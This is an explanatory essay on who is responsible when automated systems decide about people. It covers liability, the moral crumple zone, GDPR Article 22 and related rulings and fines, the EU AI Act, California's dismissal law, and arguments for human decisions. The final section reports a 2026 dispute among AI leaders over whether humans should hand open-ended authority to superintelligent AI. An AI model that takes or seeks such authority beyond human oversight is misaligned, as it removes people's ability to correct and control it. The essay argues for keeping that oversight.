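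Governments paid in Australia and Michigan. The second Robodebt claim named five senior posts and alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew or recklessly disregarded that their actions were unlawful and likely to cause harm. Beach thought it would have been hard to prove what individuals knew, but that if the claimants had done so, holding the government liable for its employees would have been "smooth sailing". Because the claim was settled, no court will decide whether the holders of those five posts were personally at fault.

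It is more reasonable to hold developers responsible when the operator could not have discovered the fault, for instance because the developer kept the model secret or reported misleading test results. Michigan claimants also sued private companies involved with MiDAS, including SAS Institute. A developer that is sued can reply that it built what the customer ordered. In the Michigan case, the Sixth Circuit notes that the agency wanted software to decide as much of the process as possible.

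Insurers can make sure victims get paid, and they have reason to demand evidence of safety before they set a price. But a large premium may still be cheaper than fixing the software, and insurance doesn't establish who was to blame.

#### The moral crumple zone

The reviewer is often the easiest person to blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failures, even when that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

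The fatal Uber crash in Arizona fits the pattern only partly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company had no criminal liability, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was watching television and deserved some of the blame, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its drivers or counter the inattention that automation encourages. Elish's argument does not excuse careless operators, but it is a reason to keep investigating after finding one.

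*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when a system restricts their choices. The 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone and had to choose an action in ten emergencies. Depending on the group, the software let them choose from all six possible actions or from only four, two or one of them, and they could also reject them all. The last flight crashed whatever they did.

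Participants with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. They also made the best decisions in the earlier flights, because the software always left the right action available. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference to accuracy or feelings of responsibility. The participants were not professionals, nobody could get hurt, and feeling responsible is not the same as deserving blame. Still, the experiment illustrates how removing reviewers' choices can make a system safer. But reviewers who can only approve have no real control, so it makes little sense for organisations to keep them there to take responsibility.

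Faas and colleagues draw on a common philosophical view that people are responsible for a harm only if they helped cause it and understood enough about the situation. By that standard, it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a careless approval if they had the file, the time and the power to refuse. If reviewers must decide a case every few seconds, they are much less responsible, and the manager who set that pace should bear more of the responsibility.

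#### The responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person gets blamed. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the possibility that nobody deserves blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns its own rules from data, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to foresee a particular harmful decision. It then seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

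One reply is that people choose to release systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict. A driver who speeds through fog can't foresee which pedestrian will step into the road but is responsible for taking the risk. Similarly, a company that skips testing or ignores complaints is to blame for the resulting errors, even if it couldn't have predicted each one.

This reply does not cover harm that careful people cause. A retinopathy device that passed a good trial will still miss some patients, and there may be nobody to blame when one of them loses her sight. The law can still compensate her by making the operator or developer pay regardless of fault, as many countries do with the owners of dangerous animals. The payment covers her costs, but it may not satisfy a patient who wants somebody to admit wronging her.

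The philosopher John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices, such as who gets the last intensive care bed, harm somebody whatever is decided, and Danaher argues that leaving them to a machine can spare people a moral burden. This argument is risky when a government agency uses it, because the agency may be eager to avoid blame for choices it could have made better.

People wrote the rules for Robodebt and MiDAS and could predict what those rules would do, so neither system created the responsibility gap that Matthias describes. Responsibility was still hard to assign because many officials each played a small part and could point to someone else who had approved the plan. Keeping a record of who approved the rule, who saw the test results and who could have stopped the system would make it harder to shift blame in this way.

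#### When software renews a prescription

Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. If a doctor's prescription harms a patient, the doctor who signed it is normally responsible. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether a company whose AI renews the prescription has the same responsibility. Courts have not decided this, mostly because nobody has brought them a case.

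Doctronic says it has the first malpractice insurance policy of its kind for AI, but its terms of service disclaim liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Liability insurance generally pays only what the insured company legally owes, so if a court upheld the disclaimer, an injured patient might get nothing from the policy. A court might well reject the disclaimer, since US courts are often reluctant to let medical providers use contracts to avoid liability for negligence, but the patient would have to sue to get a ruling.

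As long as doctors approve every renewal, a patient can try to hold the doctor responsible. But that doctor may have seen only what the chatbot collected, which makes the position a likely moral crumple zone. Once doctors check only a sample of renewals, most patients will have no doctor to sue and will have to sue the company, or perhaps the pharmacy. Before anyone is hurt, Utah could settle who is liable by requiring Doctronic, as a condition of the pilot, to accept the same liability for each renewal as a doctor who had signed it.

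## Laws and arguments for a human decision

Liability compensates people after a decision has harmed them. Some laws restrict in advance what software may decide without a person, however accurate the software is. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision, but only if the decision rests "solely on automated processing" and has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

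A tax assessment has a legal effect because it changes what someone owes. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. A film recommendation would have neither kind of effect.

Paragraph 2 allows such decisions in three situations:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the person. A lender with 100,000 online applications a year has a better argument for this than one with ten a week. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work.
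- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Finland's rules for automated tax assessments take this route.
- **Explicit consent.** Consent must be free, so a lender that relies on it should offer a person's decision to applicants who say no.

Paragraph 3 requires an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 allows the use of sensitive data, such as health or religion, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and also requires safeguards.

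None of these conditions depends on the model's error rate. A lender needs one of the three exceptions even if its model is nearly perfect, and can qualify for one with a mediocre model. Article 22 governs whether a decision can be fully automated, while other parts of the GDPR require fair processing and accurate data.

The European Commission proposed loosening the article in November 2025, partly by making clear that automation can be necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Talks with the European Parliament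 come next, and the 2016 wording applies until they produce a new law.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said its customers made the lending decisions.

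The regional data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that it can, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the EU court's first interpretation of Article 22.

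The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

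The ruling still allows credit scores, but a score with this much influence must fall under one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one.

An agency in the EU would now find it harder to use the UK Home Office's defence that its visa tool didn't decide applications. But that tool affected how much scrutiny an application got, while a low credit score nearly always led to a refusal. The judges did not say how often a lender must follow credit scores to count as drawing "strongly" on them. If loan officers approved a third of the applicants whose scores indicated refusal, both the lender and the credit bureau could argue that the officers were making the decisions.

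### When a person's involvement counts

That argument would depend on what the officers did. The 2018 guidelines say an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person for show. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023, in a lawsuit drivers brought against Uber. The company said its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases before deactivating their accounts for fraud. The judges found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic.

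Lawyers call the standard "meaningful human involvement". It mostly concerns the conditions of a review, such as the reviewer's authority, time and information. The test is practical because a court can check those conditions from job descriptions and log files. But meeting the standard is only weak evidence that a review catches errors, since reviewers who work in good conditions still miss them.

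### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about it. The case began in France with a complaint on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it detected signs of fraud or if the driver's customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825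 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

The effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

Uber disputes several of the findings. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation. Uber also denies ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. It calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

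That number covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. Even short suspensions could matter a good deal to a driver. One who earns €150 a day loses €450 in three days, perhaps a week's rent. But a company that suspects fraud has good reason to act at once, and the regulators' published summaries don't include how often the software was wrong. That figure wasn't needed, because the authority can find a breach of Article 22 without finding a single mistaken suspension.

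The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after one of €1.2 billion against Meta. It came to about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), and the law allows up to 4 percent. The European Data Protection Board says Uber has stopped the practices. The company has appealed, and as of October no court had given a final judgment. A ruling could settle whether a short suspension is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. If the judges accept that there was no human review, the ruling will probably do less to clarify how much review is enough.

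### The UK's reversal of the default

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Articles 22A to 22D, in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, generally permit significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

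The main exception concerns sensitive data, such as health records. Software may use this data to make a significant decision only with explicit consent, or if a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. An organisation also can't automate significant decisions if it relies on a new list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing crime, to justify using the data.

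The change may be small for an online lender, which could often rely on the contract exception before. A credit bureau gains more because it usually has no contract with the people it scores. Under EU rules it may therefore struggle to find an exception, while in the UK it mainly has to provide the safeguards.

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The law doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can issue regulations, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament, on whether a certain kind of review qualifies. This could give organisations certainty, but it also lets a government that makes many automated decisions propose the minimum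 level of review.

In its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, written under the old law, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said that people doing such a review should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the input data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. A loan officer who sees only a score and an "approve" button would not meet most of these conditions.

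### Oversight and data under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds to the GDPR's rules on decisions about people by regulating the AI systems themselves. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

Article 10 requires developers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. For the invented lender, this would mean asking about the applicants it refused. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a recent amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

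Under Article 14, developers must build the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These articles don't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a company could comply with a human on the loop. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can relax this requirement for the police and border authorities.

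The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, now have until 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). High-risk systems inside products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry group Leaseurope (2026).

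### California's law on dismissals

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information.

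Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for packing too slowly. A manager who only rereads the score and agrees with it has presumably not corroborated it. The manager would need other evidence, such as maintenance records showing that the conveyor belt was working on those days. This requirement is more concrete than the British test because it requires evidence as well as human involvement. Its effect will depend heavily on when courts think an employer relies "primarily" on a system.

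The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers of any size (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Its definition of an automated system includes statistical tools that only assist a human decision, whether or not anyone markets them as AI. Workers will have the right to know that such a system was used against them and to request the data (California State Senate, *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours*, 2026).

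In October 2025, Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that also covered hiring and promotion. He complained, according to HR Dive, that the bill imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Trade unions sponsored the new law, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties.

| Law | May software decide alone? | What must a person do? | Start |
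|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under the contract, law or consent exception | Intervene if the affected person asks, under the contract and consent exceptions | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Usually, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Intervene if the affected person asks | 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Usually, if other laws allow it | Oversee the system and be able to stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
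| California SB 947 | Not to discipline or dismiss a worker | Corroborate a decision that relies primarily on the system | 1 July 2027 |

### Laws that require automation

Other laws require machines to act without a human decision. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, every new car sold in the EU since July 2024 must have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. A US rule adopted in 2024 gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit similar systems.

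Aviation rules go further and require people to follow a machine's instructions. Airliners carry a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the system told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but an air traffic controller told the second crew to descend. Both crews descended, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller contradicts it.

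Lawmakers can require automatic braking because nobody disputes that the collision should be avoided, there is no time for discussion, and the system doesn't judge anyone's honesty or merit. Even so, under the EU regulation, drivers must be able to override the system. A loan refusal or a dismissal differs in all three respects, but these differences alone don't show that a person should make the decision.

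### Reasons to want a person anyway

If an algorithm makes fewer errors than a person, requiring a human decision means accepting more wrong decisions. Supporters of a right to a human decision therefore need reasons other than average accuracy. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the main ones in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

#### Being heard

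Two Uber drivers might take the same long detour, one to raise the fare and the other because a passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy. Their location data would be identical, so the honest driver's only protection would be the chance to explain. A hearing can correct errors, but many people also value it for its own sake, as a sign that the organisation takes them seriously.

Under US constitutional law, courts mostly consider the first benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government could stop disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing. Courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and how much an extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. If each hearing costs $200 and a wrongful refusal does $5,000 of harm, hearings are worth their cost when they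 prevent more than one wrongful refusal per 25 hearings.

That same year, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that this calculation leaves out dignity. The criticism is fair, but dignity doesn't require a person to make every first decision. Software could collect the driver's explanation before acting, and a person could hear the case if the driver was still unhappy. However, drivers can explain themselves on a form only if it has a place for their explanation, and some people will feel unheard until a person has listened to them.

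#### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns defends human judgement on the ground of individual justice, by which Binns means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A learned model can't do this, because it works by generalising from them. Adding data helps only up to a point. For example, Uber could add a button for passengers to confirm a detour, but other honest drivers would have reasons that no button covered.

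One reply is that people generalise too. A manager who believes the driver's story about the pharmacy may be relying on a sense that liars give fewer details. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even judgements that seem individual rest on such generalisations. But a person can at least ask a new question and learn something that no dataset recorded, and Binns's argument depends on little else.

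Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with other kinds of fairness, especially consistency. If managers may make exceptions, drivers who are articulate or who speak the manager's language will probably get more of them. If software selects the unusual cases for human review, it may miss the people who need that review.

#### Reasons a person can dispute

OQ could not properly challenge her score because SCHUFA kept the factors and weights secret. A bank official who refused her in person would at least have had to give a reason, such as "you missed two payments in March", which she could have disputed by showing her bank statements.

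EU law now entitles people in her position to more information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

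The reason a person gives for a decision may not be the real one. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that investigators can rerun an algorithm with one fact changed, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the answer changes. They can't do the same with a manager's past decision. But rerunning an algorithm requires access to it, and most refused applicants don't have that access.

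Human decisions can also be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compares US asylum decisions. In the Miami immigration court, Colombians had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. A human decided each of these cases, and many applicants presumably received reasons, but the outcome may have depended more on which judge they had than on anything they said.

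#### Democratic control

Officials who apply a rule can notice that it is cruel and refuse to enforce it, delay enforcing it or tell a newspaper. Replacing them with software removes people who might object. But such objections can't be relied on to stop a bad scheme, since officials and lawyers who knew about Robodebt's problems did not stop it for years.

Software can even make democratic control easier. Programmers can't leave the income limit in a benefits system to common sense, so somebody has to choose an exact number, which a parliament could debate. But this precision doesn't help voters if the agency or its supplier keeps the rule secret.

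The argument therefore supports public authority over the rules more than it supports having an official decide each case, because a clerk who must follow the same secret rule as the algorithm adds very little democratic control.

#### Huq's alternative

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. People could challenge a system in court for being inaccurate or discriminatory, rather than insisting that a person replace it. This would address errors that affect thousands of people, and it fits the evidence that adding a human reviewer often makes decisions worse.

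It does less for someone whose case is unusual. An algorithm can be well calibrated across a population and still make errors in a smaller group, as with the self-employed loan applicants. A court could order better data on the self-employed because there are many of them, but it could hardly do so for a driver with a unique reason for a detour.

The two rights are compatible, and together they seem stronger than either alone. Huq's right covers the quality of the system, while a right to contest a decision to a human reviewer covers facts that the system lacks. The arguments above don't support having a person approve every routine case beforehand, which is slow and expensive and gives most people neither a hearing nor individual attention. Few people contest decisions, as Robodebt's recipients showed, so an organisation that relies on contests has to make it very easy to ask for a person.

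### What affected people prefer

Surveys don't show that people generally want humans to make decisions. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo, Helberger and colleagues, 2020) asked 958 Dutch adults about decisions in health, justice and the media. Respondents worried about the risks of automated decisions in general, but when they judged specific decisions, they often rated AI as highly as human experts or higher.

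In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee found that people considered an algorithm as fair as a manager at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, tasks they thought required human skills.

In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (2024), Bansak and Paulson showed 9,000 people the error rates of different decision-makers for bail and loans and asked them to choose between them. When performance was equal, people leaned towards humans. This preference came from respondents who expected humans to do better in real life, while another group preferred algorithms because they expected algorithms to do better. Both groups wanted the same things from a decision-maker, which suggests that many people care who decides mainly because they take it as a sign of how good the decision will be.

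*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that Americans considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but that the gap narrowed when the AI offered a hearing and an understandable decision. People evidently value human judges partly because they listen and give reasons.

The result of the decision can also affect these views. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) found that customers were less pleased by an acceptance from an algorithm than by one from a person, perhaps because they took less personal credit for it. After a refusal, it made much less difference who had decided.

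Most participants in such studies judge imaginary cases. Someone who has lost a month's income to a suspended account may care far more about reaching a person. Majority preferences also can't settle whether there should be a right to a human decision, because rights protect people whom the majority's preferred arrangement fails.

### A bounded task and open-ended authority

The laws and studies above concern specific decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or suspend an account. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about the much larger question of whether people should ever hand decision-making power to a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human.

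Axios (2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will surrender its free will and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

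Amodei called the suggestion that he favours surrendering human free will "absurd", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

That distinction is sound regardless of what Anthropic's employees believe. Driverless taxis and implanted defibrillators both make life-critical decisions, but within limits that people set. People can test these machines because they have decided what each one is for and how to tell when it fails.

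A system with open-ended authority would also choose the aims. The invented lender's software, for example, would set R, the cost of refusing a good payer, as well as estimate who will default. Tests against past defaults can't show what R should be, so evidence that algorithms predict better than experts is not evidence that they should have open-ended authority.

The boundary may be hard to maintain if an agency automates one bounded task at a time. A benefits agency could automate eligibility decisions, then fraud checks, then the first stage of appeals, and test each system separately. A claimant could then go through all three without meeting anyone with the power to question the rule, even though no official ever decided to give software that much authority.
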